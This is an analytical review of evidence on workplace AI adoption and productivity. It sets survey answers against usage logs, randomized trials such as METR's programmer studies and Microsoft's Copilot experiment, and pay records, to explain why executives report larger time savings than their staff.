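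Those records show that at least 70% of the engineers used AI. The true share could be as high as 100%, because the system doesn't meter chatbots or other assistants. The 178 didn't seem to be falling behind, either. In the weeks before the usage records began, they submitted slightly more changes to the company's code than the others, though the difference could be chance.

Logs are also a poor guide to how much help someone gets. JetBrains' system counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for. Over five weeks, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. Most tokens are earlier parts of the conversation, which the software resends at every turn, so one long session can use far more than several short ones that are just as helpful.

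Among weeks in which engineers submitted similar numbers of code changes, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. When an engineer doubled their token use, they submitted only about 10% more changes. The logs don't record what each request was for, so they can't show whether the remaining tokens went to research, planning or failed attempts. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that developers who used AI typed and deleted significantly more than those who didn't, which could mean they got more done or had more to fix.

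Employees can also change what a log shows when they know managers are watching. Agarwal and colleagues mention a dashboard at Meta on which staff competed to use the most tokens, and minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce. Reports of employees running up their usage are still anecdotal. But pointless requests look the same in a log as useful ones, so employees who want to impress their managers can inflate their logged use as well as their survey answers.

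### Personal accounts and undisclosed use

Employers' records also leave out AI use on personal accounts, which seems to be common. The research company Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026. Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked* reports that 88% of employees with access to company AI tools also use personal ones for work. Those who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company tools.

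The 88% leaves out people whose employer provides no AI, though the article takes it to mean almost everyone. The Australian part of the research gives an idea of how much that matters. Gartner (2026) reports that 38% of the 574 Australian respondents work in roles where their employer expects them to use AI. Of these, 85% have company tools and 86% also use personal ones. People who are expected to use AI and also use personal tools therefore make up between 28% and 33% of all respondents, depending on whether the 86% refers to everyone expected to use AI or only to those with company tools. Others may use personal tools without being expected to use AI.

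Counting companies rather than employees can make personal use look even more widespread. Fortune cites a 2025 MIT study in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. In a company of 250 people, if each person has a 1% chance of using a personal account, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. The MIT figure could therefore be accurate even if very few employees used personal accounts.

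Employees who use a personal account are not necessarily hiding it, since many employers know about it or don't mind. Surveys that ask directly about concealment also find high rates. WalkMe, an SAP-owned company that sells software for helping employees use other software, surveyed more than 1,000 American workers in 2025. Of these, 48.8% said they had hidden their use of AI at work to avoid judgment (reported in Lichtenberg, 2025). WalkMe has an interest in this result because its customers are employers worried about hidden AI use.

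Concealment may have declined since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, reports that the share of workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. According to WalkMe, all 2,037 people in the 2026 survey used AI at work. If the 2025 survey included non-users, who have no AI work to pass off, the decline among users was larger.

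The same workers also felt pressure to seem knowledgeable about AI. In 2025, 45.2% admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, and in 2026, 28.3% did. An office can easily include both people who hide their chatbot use and people who exaggerate it. Top executives can have something to hide too, as Lichtenberg lists them among the heavy users who often lack their company's approval.

Undisclosed use probably distorts anonymous polls less than these figures suggest. The 48.8% who had hidden their AI use at work admitted this to a pollster, so they would presumably also admit to using AI. Concealment matters more when the employer runs the survey, or when a pollster asks leaders about their staff's use.

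### No direct test by rank

No published study appears to have compared software logs with survey answers separately for leaders and staff, which would directly test whether leaders misreport their use more. Two employers had much of the data needed. At Microsoft, 127 managers and 604 other employees shared their logs, but the survey asked managers about their teams and mostly didn't ask how often they used the tools themselves. JetBrains had logs, a directory identifying managers and a staff survey, but the survey was anonymous, so researchers couldn't match anyone's answers to their records.

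Existing studies suggest that misreporting would have to be large to explain the whole gap between leaders' and individual contributors' reported use. In Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026, 51% of leaders and 26% of individual contributors reported regular use. If the leaders answered accurately, hidden use could account for the gap only if nearly as many individual contributors concealed regular use as reported it. The students' answers captured about 92% of the use in their logs. If individual contributors under-reported by the same proportion, their true rate would be about 28%, and the gap would shrink from 25 points to 23. If individual contributors answered accurately, about half of the leaders who reported regular use would have to be exaggerating. Either is possible, but would take far more misreporting than the student experiment found.

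## Timed work and pay records compared with reported savings

People can remember how often they used a chatbot last week. To say how much time it saved, they also have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, and there is no record to check that estimate against. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who works with AI, or on which tasks, and comparing the results. In the best-known experiment of this kind, programmers using early-2025 tools believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Later measurements suggest that newer tools do make programmers faster. Among office workers, researchers have found some savings on email and documents, but far less than a working day a week.

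### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers. All 16 regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write, and they had an average of five years' experience on those projects. METR paid them $150 an hour.

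Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens as they worked. When a job was finished, another contributor typically reviewed it, and the programmer reported how long it had taken, including any changes the reviewer wanted. The average job took two hours.

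Because the coin flip came after the programmers had defined the jobs, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. They also never had to imagine anything to produce the main result. They timed jobs they had just finished, and the researchers compared the two groups of jobs:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The published estimate also adjusts for how hard the programmers expected each job to be.

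| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The margin of error runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the measured slowdown is probably not due to chance, but it could have been slight.

The estimate the programmers gave afterwards is the part of the trial most like a workplace survey answer. A job that takes an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it. A programmer who believes AI cut the time by 20% will think the job would have taken 89 minutes by hand. If a pollster asks how much longer she would have needed without AI, she will say 18 minutes, when she actually lost 11.

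Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Much of what contributors needed to know was not written down where the AI could read it. The AI's suggestions were often not good enough to use. The programmers also expected too much of the AI, so they kept using it when it was slowing them down.

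The programmers in the trial reported their own times, which may be inaccurate. But a programmer who always rounds up to the nearest half-hour does so with and without AI, so the comparison hardly changes. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29% of the time the programmers worked, to see what they were doing.

A trial of 16 people can't show how AI affects programmers in general, and the researchers don't suggest it can. They warn that the result doesn't carry over to other kinds of work or to later AI systems. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. But these were skilled people who were paid to take part, and after months of work they were still wrong about whether the tool was helping them. That finding seems likely to carry over.

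### The same experiment with newer tools

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original programmers finished tasks 18% faster when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new programmers were 4% faster, with a margin from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include no effect, although the original group's estimate has moved 37 percentage points from the 19% slowdown in the first experiment.

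METR regards these figures as very weak evidence about the size of the gain, and likely too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made both problems worse.

An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if participants leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would shorten six of them by 5% and the other four by half. It would save her 2.3 hours out of ten, or 23%. If she leaves those four out of the experiment, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

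Some programmers also failed to finish jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. Others had trouble saying how long a job had taken because they did something else while a coding agent worked on it.

Researchers can keep people in an experiment by not asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't measure the total time saved. But it shows that a change of model within a single year can make a large difference on this kind of task, and that the 19% slowdown was measured with tools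 that few programmers would now choose.

### Faster work and more valuable work

People's own estimates of their productivity gains have not become much easier to interpret as AI tools have improved. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which, taken literally, would mean doing 120 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week.

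METR also asked respondents, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Estimates of speed and value can differ because people with AI take on work that they would never have done by hand. Suppose an engineer spends six hours of her day on her usual work, and in the other two gets an agent to build a set of charts that would have taken her 20 hours. She has done 26 hours' worth of work in eight, so she is more than three times as fast. But if the charts are worth about as much to her employer as four hours of her usual work, she has produced ten hours' worth of value in eight, or 1.25 times as much.

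The same distinction matters for estimates that don't depend on memory. From transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, METR (2026) estimated that the same tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long by hand. The author considers this a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people pick tasks that suit the agent and the estimate leaves out the rest of their work.

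METR has some doubts about its survey answers too. Its own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could see public work by two of them and were confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is also weak, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part and many of the other respondents came from its own staff and their contacts.

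The median respondent thought in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason not to treat the 1.3 as a measurement.

### How the measure changes the result

Researchers have tested AI more on programming than on any other kind of work, and two reviews from 2026 show how much the results depend on the method. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) collected 45 papers on AI coding assistants. They extracted 167 results from the 27 papers that set out to study productivity and sorted them by direction of effect.

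| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What programmers perceived (90 results) | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| What researchers measured objectively (77 results) | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

The gap of 16 or 17 points suggests that programmers' impressions are more favorable than the measurements, but the comparison is imperfect because the two rows come largely from different studies of different people. The reviewers also counted a statistically tested result as neutral if it wasn't significant, so a small experiment can miss a real gain and count as neutral, while a survey in which most people tick "faster" counts as positive.

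Some of the questions could hardly have produced a negative result. Someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse. Wittig and colleagues point out that such answers tend to be counted as neutral.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of programming with AI, argue that the effect shrinks as researchers measure more of the work. Four of the results they discuss look contradictory until one sees what each of them measured:

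| What was measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Time to write one small program chosen by GitHub, which sells a coding assistant | 55% less |
| Tasks finished per week in a field experiment at three organisations | 26% more |
| Time on real jobs in mature projects (Becker and colleagues) | 19% more |
| Time that code spends in review, from software logs | 441% more |

Someone who writes code twice as fast may be sending more of it to a colleague to check. The writer does save time, but a survey of the writer doesn't count the colleague's extra hours. The logs in the last row can't show how much of the increase AI caused, though, because AI use was not randomly assigned.

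Michels and colleagues suggest that AI speeds up work on new code and does little for old code, or slows it down. They note that no study was designed to test this. The studies used three generations of models, so the earlier results can't be compared directly with the later ones. Michels and colleagues also wrongly describe METR's second experiment as leaving the original programmers' result essentially unchanged. That result went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up.

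### Office workers with and without Copilot

Most executives spend their days on email, documents and meetings, so an experiment on office software is a better guide to their work than one on programming. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 mostly multinational firms. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Firms could buy only a few licences at the time, so each randomly chose half of a pool of suitable staff to get one. The firms joined in late 2023 and early 2024, and were meant to keep those assignments for at least six months.

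Microsoft's software recorded when people read emails, edited documents and attended meetings before and after the draw. The researchers couldn't see what anybody wrote, so they can't say whether the work got better or worse. People without a licence could still use ChatGPT if their employer allowed it, so the experiment measures the effect of adding Copilot to whatever else they had.

In an average week, 38% of people with a licence used it, ranging from 9% at one firm to 75% at another. The researchers therefore published two estimates, the average effect of receiving a licence, whether or not people used it, and the effect on people who did use it. The second is roughly the first divided by the share of users. Receiving a licence cut time spent reading email by an average of 12.3 minutes a week, and dividing that by 0.38 gives about 32 minutes for people who used it, close to the 31 in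 the paper. This calculation assumes that an unused licence has no effect.

| Logged activity | Average without Copilot | Effect of a licence | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a week reading email | 170 | −12 | −31 |
| Emails read a week | 164 | −9 | −24 |
| Minutes a week in Teams meetings | 249 | +2 | +6 |
| Days to complete a Word document | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The email result is the most reliable. Users spent 18% less time reading email but answered about as many conversations as before and replied slightly sooner, so they don't seem to have been neglecting their email.

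The finding that users completed documents 12% faster is harder to interpret than the paper's summary suggests. The paper counts calendar days from the first edit until 90% of the edits are done, so a weekend when nobody touches the document adds two days. The average also fell mainly because people finished more short documents, while the number that took over a week stayed the same. If a manager who writes one ten-day report also starts writing a one-day memo, her average drops from 10 days to 5.5, although the report takes as long as before.

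Meetings didn't get shorter, even though people used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, than anywhere else. The small increases in the table could be due to chance. People with licences joined slightly more meetings late and left slightly more early. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may hold more meetings if meetings improve. They also note that most colleagues had no licence, and the effect could differ where everyone has one.

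The half hour a week that Copilot users saved on email is far less than the 2.2 hours that American users of generative AI reported saving in late 2024. Both figures could be right, because the logs don't quantify time saved on drafting, searching or analysis. But to reach 2.2 hours, Copilot users would have needed to save more than three times as much time on all that other work as they did on email.

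### The British government's trials

The British government tried the same software on a much larger group, without a lottery to decide who got it. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 civil servants at 12 organisations, who had Copilot for three months from the end of September 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

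A saving of 26 minutes a day adds up to two hours and ten minutes over five days, almost exactly what American users reported to the Real-Time Population Survey that November. Both figures are estimates rather than timed measurements.

The Department for Business and Trade checked employees' estimates of the time Copilot saved them. It gave out 1,000 licences between October and December 2024, mostly to volunteers, and published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* in 2025. Some participants kept diaries of the time they saved. Evaluators also watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot, and examined records of how often staff used it.

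| Observed task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | Faster, by about seven minutes | Worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

For data analysis, people wrote in their diaries that Copilot had saved them time, but those the evaluators watched took longer with it than without it. These office workers made the same mistake as the programmers, who used a different tool. For summaries, the diaries and the observations both showed a saving, so the error seems to depend on the task. People may be quite good at judging how much AI helps with a job they can check at a glance.

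The usage records are also hard to reconcile with large savings. Staff took a little over one action a day in Copilot on average. If the 20,000 civil servants in the larger trial used it as rarely, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to produce their reported savings of 26 minutes a day. Using Copilot to summarize a long report might save that much time, but using it to write an email wouldn't. The department found no robust evidence that the time its staff saved had made it more productive.

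### Pay and hours in Denmark

Experiments last a few months and rarely track what happens to the time saved. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to Denmark's official records of everyone's pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, including accounting, teaching and software development.

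Dillon and colleagues cite the first survey as finding that 27% of these workers used ChatGPT for work by the end of 2023, a year after its release. Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. That is roughly half of what American users reported in late 2024.

To see whether the savings affected pay, Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings between people who took up chatbots and people who didn't. People who choose to use a chatbot may be ambitious workers whose pay would have risen anyway, so they also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. In both comparisons, the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the margin of error ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

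The reported savings could still have been real. If a worker saves 2.8% of her hours and spends them on equally useful work, her output per hour rises by 2.9%. Her pay would rise by as much only if her employer noticed and passed on the whole gain. With a margin of 1%, at most about a third of any real savings reached people's pay. Pay in Denmark often follows collective agreements, and it would be surprising if these had adjusted within two years to something most employers couldn't yet measure.

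Recorded hours are more informative than pay. They didn't fall, so people weren't officially going home early. The hour reported as saved either went into more work, better work or an easier day, or was never saved, and pay records can't show which. The study is much better evidence against claims of very large savings. If a large share of these workers had really been saving a day a week, it is hard to believe that neither their pay nor their hours would have changed.

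### What carries over to executives

No published study appears to have timed executives' own work with and without AI. Their work is hard to divide into tasks, few would agree to be randomly assigned to use AI or not, and each firm has only a few executives. The evidence on whether people judge their time savings correctly comes from programmers, civil servants and office workers.

The Copilot experiment comes closest, because some of the firms shared job titles and the researchers could separate managers from individual contributors.

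| Effect of a licence | Individual contributors | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails read a week | −5 (from 131) | −10 (from 199) |
| Minutes a week reading email | −8 (from 157) | −5 (from 221) |
| Minutes taken to reply | −44 (from 434) | +6 (from 446) |

Managers had more email to read and skipped more of it, but there is no sign that they saved more time. The groups are small, the three-minute difference in reading time saved could easily be due to chance, and most of these managers are not executives. Still, if Copilot saved managers several times as much time as their staff, as executives in Section's survey report, some of that difference might have shown up in their email time. Managers without Copilot spent less than four hours a week reading email, so an executive who saves eight hours a week must be saving most of them on something else.

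The trials show that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. They don't show that the large savings executives report are illusory, because the programmers were individual contributors, and so presumably were most of the civil servants. As with reports of use, an error of the same size at every rank would leave the gap between ranks unchanged.

If everyone overstates their savings by the same proportion, by contrast, the error widens any real gap in hours between groups but can't create one. Suppose executives really save four hours a week and non-managers one, and everyone reports double the truth. The executives will report eight hours and the non-managers two, which are about the averages in Section's survey. The reported gap is six hours instead of three, and a survey that counts people who save a full working day will include all of the executives and none of the non-managers,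 though nobody really saves that much. The executives do still save four times as much as the non-managers. If both groups really saved one hour, both would report two.

To create a gap between the two groups' reported savings, executives would have to misjudge their savings differently from everybody else. If both groups in Section's survey really saved two hours a week, executives would be overstating their savings by six hours and non-managers by nothing. An error that large is possible. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their time savings by 39 percentage points, and an executive who was as wrong about 15 hours of work would be off by about six hours. But non-managers would then have to avoid a mistake that METR's programmers made even while researchers were studying them.

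METR recommends that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable AI has made their employees' work, because it suspects managers would give more grounded answers than employees give about themselves. METR hasn't tested this, and nobody has tested how well managers judge their own gains.

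## Why leaders report larger gains

Something must differ between leaders and their staff, because an error that everyone makes in the same way can't create a gap between them. Leaders may gain more from AI because of their work, their tools and training, or what happens to the time they save. Or they may gain no more than their staff but describe their gains more generously. Each possibility would lead to slightly different survey results, and a few surveys are detailed enough to check for these differences.

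### The work leaders do

Chatbots are good at drafting, summarising and planning, and leaders do a lot of all three. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, gives this as one reason leaders use AI more than the people under them. If it is also the main reason they gain more, people who do similar work should report similar gains whatever their rank.

Some evidence fits that prediction. In the Real-Time Population Survey, managers saved only a slightly larger share of their working hours than accountants and analysts did. In BCG's survey, frontline marketing staff who use AI regularly were as likely as leaders to report saving a full day a week.

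The number of purposes people use AI for seems to matter more than which purposes they are. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 45% of people who used AI for one or two work purposes reported a positive effect on their productivity, compared with 66% for three or four, 78% for five or six and 90% for seven or more. The differences between kinds of use were much smaller, with 77% of people who used AI for coding reporting a positive effect, 76% for making slides and 68% for writing and editing. Writing ranked near the bottom of the list, which casts doubt on the explanation that leaders gain more because they write so much.

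Gallup doesn't give the number of uses by rank alongside these figures, but a made-up example shows how large a gap differences in the number of uses could create. Suppose leaders are spread evenly across Gallup's four groups, while half of individual contributors use AI for one or two purposes, a quarter for three or four, 15% for five or six and 10% for seven or more. Then 70% of leaders and 60% of individual contributors would report a positive effect, even if people with the same number of uses gained the same amount regardless of rank. Public-sector supervisors and their staff differed by about that much in the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues.

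People may also use AI for more tasks because it has already helped them. Someone who finds that a chatbot writes good minutes may try it on a budget, but someone whose first three attempts were useless may stop there. In that case, telling an employee to find seven uses for AI wouldn't make her as productive as people who found seven by themselves.

The main problem with this explanation is that top executives use AI very little, averaging 1.7 hours a week in the United States according to Yotzov and colleagues. An executive could use AI for seven purposes in that time, spending ten minutes a week on each. But to save eight hours, she would have to save nearly five hours for every hour of use, about 13 times the average user's rate in the economists' survey. Suitable tasks could make an hour of AI somewhat more valuable to an executive than to a clerk, but a 13-fold difference is hard to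 believe.

Rank also seems to matter among people in the same occupation at the same company. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, analysed 12 million reviews that American employees had posted on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously. A model used job titles and career histories to place each reviewer on a seven-level scale from entry level to senior executive. Within the same firm, year and occupation, senior people mentioned AI more often than junior people. Seniority was also linked more than twice as strongly to mentions under "pros" as to mentions under "cons".

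Occupation predicted AI mentions less well than seniority did. When Keum and Wang compared people within the same firm, the link between AI mentions and how well an occupation suits AI shrank by more than three-quarters, while the link with seniority shrank by about half.

Differences in tasks could still play a part, because a senior partner and a junior associate are both lawyers but spend their days quite differently. Praise for AI in a review is also not a measure of time saved. Fewer than 1% of reviews in 2026 mentioned AI, and the reviewers who did probably felt more strongly about it than most. Differences in tasks probably explain much of the gap in Gallup's surveys, where individual contributors include nurses and cashiers. They explain less of it in surveys of office workers, and very little of the full day a week that many executives in Section's survey report saving.

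### Access, training and encouragement

Leaders may gain more because companies give them more AI tools and training. In Section's autumn 2025 survey, 80% of executives and 32% of individual contributors said they had access to AI tools. For AI training, the figures were 81% and 27%. Only 7% of individual contributors said their manager expected them to use AI daily. Section's press release, *85% of Enterprise Employees Aren't Using AI to Drive Business Value*, describes individual contributors as "48% less likely" to have access to tools, but 48 is the difference in percentage points, and they were 60% less likely in relative terms.

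Access to company tools can't fully explain why leaders report larger gains, even in Section's own results. 40% of non-managers said they saved no time with AI, so 60% saved some. If those figures include people who never use AI, as they probably do, at least 28% of non-managers were saving time without access to company tools, presumably on personal accounts. Some of the 48-point difference may also reflect who knows about the tools, since executives bought them.

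In Gallup's data, access to AI explains very little of the gap in use between leaders and staff. In February 2026, according to Kemp, frequent users made up 67% of leaders at organisations that supply AI. The share was 46% among individual contributors, with managers (52%) and project managers (50%) in between. The gap between leaders and individual contributors at these organisations was 21 points, compared with 21 points across all employers in late 2025 and 25 points in the second quarter of 2026.

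The ratio gives more support to the access explanation. Across all employers, leaders are about twice as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users, but only about one and a half times as likely where the employer supplies AI.

The test also doesn't account for unequal access inside firms. A firm that buys licences for its head office supplies AI tools, but its warehouse staff still have none, so some of the remaining 21 points may come from this difference. Employees who have a licence don't always use it, though. In Microsoft's experiment with Copilot, the share of licence holders who used it in an average week ranged from 9% at one firm to 75% at another.

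Managers' encouragement might explain some of that spread. Gallup found that 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44% of those who didn't. Only 36% strongly agreed. How well AI fits with existing systems seems to matter too. Frequent use was 88% among employees who strongly agreed that it fits well and 55% among the rest.

The 55% is suspiciously high, however. If more than half of the less satisfied group use AI frequently, more than half of all respondents must too. But only 46% of individual contributors at these organisations do, and most employees are individual contributors. Gallup must have asked a narrower group, most likely one with fewer non-users.

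*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel that repeatedly surveyed more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week than similar employees who did not. The best predictor of seeing a clear strategy was good feedback at work, and Makridis suggests that people infer the strategy from how their manager talks to them day to day. Frequent users who trusted their leaders also reported larger productivity gains, by 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), which is a large difference for a survey of attitudes.

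Leaders write the strategy, so few of them are unaware of it. In Section's survey, executives were 53 points more likely than individual contributors to say their company had a clear one. If a clear strategy causes a 27-point increase in frequent use, a 53-point difference in who sees one would create a gap in use of about 14 points (0.53 × 27), more than half the gap in Gallup's latest figures.

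The calculation assumes that a clear strategy causes people to use AI. But a worker who likes her job may, for that reason alone, say that the strategy is clear, that her bosses are trustworthy and that AI helps her. Makridis could partly check for this by comparing the same people at different times, which removes the effect of anything about them that stays constant. A clear strategy strengthened the link between frequent AI use and engagement at work by 0.21 standard deviations when he compared different people, but by only 0.06 when he followed the same people. The 27 points also come from comparing different people, so they might shrink as well.

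Makridis works for Gallup, which sells advice on management and so has an interest in finding that managers make the difference. Section has a similar interest in training, but employees who had received AI training averaged only 40 out of 100 on its test of AI skills, according to its January report. If training improves skill so little, the gap in training rates (81% against 27%) can't explain why executives report saving four times as many hours.

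### Who checks the output

Leaders can save time with AI by creating work for somebody else. For example, a director might ask a chatbot for a 20-page market analysis that would have taken her eight hours to write. She sends it to an analyst, who spends five hours discovering that two of the competitors in it don't exist. The firm saves three hours overall, but a survey would find a large gap between leaders and staff because the director would accurately report saving time and the analyst would accurately report losing it.

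Several surveys have found that checking and correcting AI output takes a lot of time. *Execs Claim AI Makes Work More Productive. Polls Show Workforces Disagree Strongly* (JL, 2026) reposts a Wall Street Journal article about a report by the software company Workday. Workday found that 85% of employees saved hours a week with AI but lost much of the gain to correcting errors and redoing work, a loss it called an "AI tax". Workday sells software with AI built in, so it benefits if employers blame the tools they already have.

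Futurism's *C-Suite Dysfunction* describes research on "workslop", low-quality AI output that looks finished but that co-workers have to fix. The researchers thought the resentment it causes might be its most alarming effect. BetterUp, the coaching company that did the research with Stanford University, sells help with relationships at work.

Glean, whose software connects AI to a company's internal documents, published the most detailed numbers. *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the 6,000 office workers surveyed in the United States, Britain and Australia spend 6.4 hours a week supervising AI, giving it information and cleaning up after it. That is 37% of the time they spend on AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported using AI for 1.8 hours a week.

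Glean's respondents either used AI exceptionally heavily or overstated their use. More than half (55%) said they had sent a digital twin to a meeting in their place. That is hard to believe, and seems to come from the kind of respondents Pew found in opt-in samples, who say yes to nearly everything. Glean, whose business is giving AI access to company information, also found that half of the people whose AI lacked this access felt worn out by it, compared with 18% of those whose AI had better access.

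Taken at face value, Glean's figures suggest that checking AI output could account for most of the gap in Section's survey, but only if executives do almost none of it. Workers say they save 11 hours and spend 6.4 hours on supervision. If the 11 hours don't already allow for that supervision, the true saving is 4.6 hours, or 58% less than reported. Suppose executives and non-managers both save eight hours before checking, and only the non-managers check. Executives would then report saving eight hours and non-managers a little over three. The averages in Section's survey are about eight and two.

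No survey shows that employees spend more time than leaders checking AI output. The Workday and Glean figures cover workers as a whole, and so does BCG's finding that 52% of respondents spend more time reviewing and correcting AI output. BCG does break down mental strain by rank, and leaders report more of it. In most companies, work also goes up to managers for review. If an analyst submits an AI-written memo, the manager has to find the mistakes in it. In software, senior programmers often review juniors' code, so more AI code could take up more of their time.

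### Who keeps the saved time

People who save the same amount of time can feel differently about it depending on how they use it. When BCG asked regular AI users whether they put the time they saved into more strategic work, 58% of frontline employees said they didn't, compared with 43% of managers and 36% of leaders. Among both frontline employees and managers, 66% said their organisation gave them limited or no guidance on how to use that time, compared with 52% of leaders, although BCG's slides describe guidance as clearer for managers than for frontline staff.

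The question about strategic work favours leaders, because strategy is their job. An insurance clerk who saves two hours on letters has no strategic work to turn to. If she handles more claims instead, she is counted in the 58%, although her employer gains as much as it would from a director who spends two extra hours on strategy. BCG also sells strategy advice, so it stands to gain if companies seem to be wasting saved time for lack of direction.

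The figures do support the simpler point that leaders decide what happens to their own time and staff often don't. Keum and Wang build part of their theory on this. Senior people gain whether AI replaces the workers below them or makes those workers faster, because the firm either spends less on wages or produces more. Junior people gain only if AI helps with their own tasks and the employer shares the benefit. An employee whose manager fills the saved hours with more work may reasonably report no gain.

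*CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves* (Zillman, 2026) describes research on "workload creep", in which employees fill the time they save with more tasks. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites studies in which workers reported longer hours and a wider range of tasks without higher productivity, while their leaders believed productivity had risen.

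Makridis found that frequent AI users at organisations without a clear strategy reported more burnout, by 0.12 standard deviations overall and 0.27 among people who had changed employers. A clear strategy offset about two-thirds of the extra burnout in the first comparison and most of it in the second. A small positive link remained in both, although Makridis writes in the abstract that the relationship tends to reverse. Burnout could also lead people to use AI, since overworked people have more reason to try it.

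Whether this explanation applies depends heavily on how the survey words the question. Suppose the clerk used to answer 40 claims a week and now answers 50 in the same 40 hours. If a pollster asks how much time AI saves her, she may say none, because she spends the saved time on more claims and still goes home at the same time. If the pollster asks how many more hours she would have needed to do the same work without AI, the right answer is ten.

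The gap between ranks should therefore be smaller in surveys that ask the second kind of question. It is much smaller in the economists' survey than in Section's, but the wording can't explain all of the difference, because the managers the economists surveyed are a far broader group than Section's executives.

### Bloom's two readings

Zillman reports that Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist and one of Yotzov's co-authors, offered two explanations in a talk for why executives in their survey expect larger productivity gains from AI than employees do. Either employees know their own work best and their bosses have "drunk the Kool Aid", or employees "probably don't see the full picture". Bloom leans towards the second explanation. He gave the example of an executive who had heard his staff discuss how AI might make them more efficient and was wondering whether to dismiss them or reshape the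 whole division.

Bloom offered his two interpretations to explain a disagreement about the future, but some people use them to explain reported time savings, which he wasn't discussing.

The best evidence that employees judge AI's gains more accurately than executives comes from a study by Mark Ma and colleagues, which Ma describes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). They compared American public companies' financial results with managers' tone when discussing AI on about 10,000 earnings calls, and with what employees wrote about AI on Glassdoor. Productivity was strongly linked to employees' feelings about AI but had no significant link to managers' optimism. If executives had seen gains that their staff had missed, managers' optimism should have had the stronger link.

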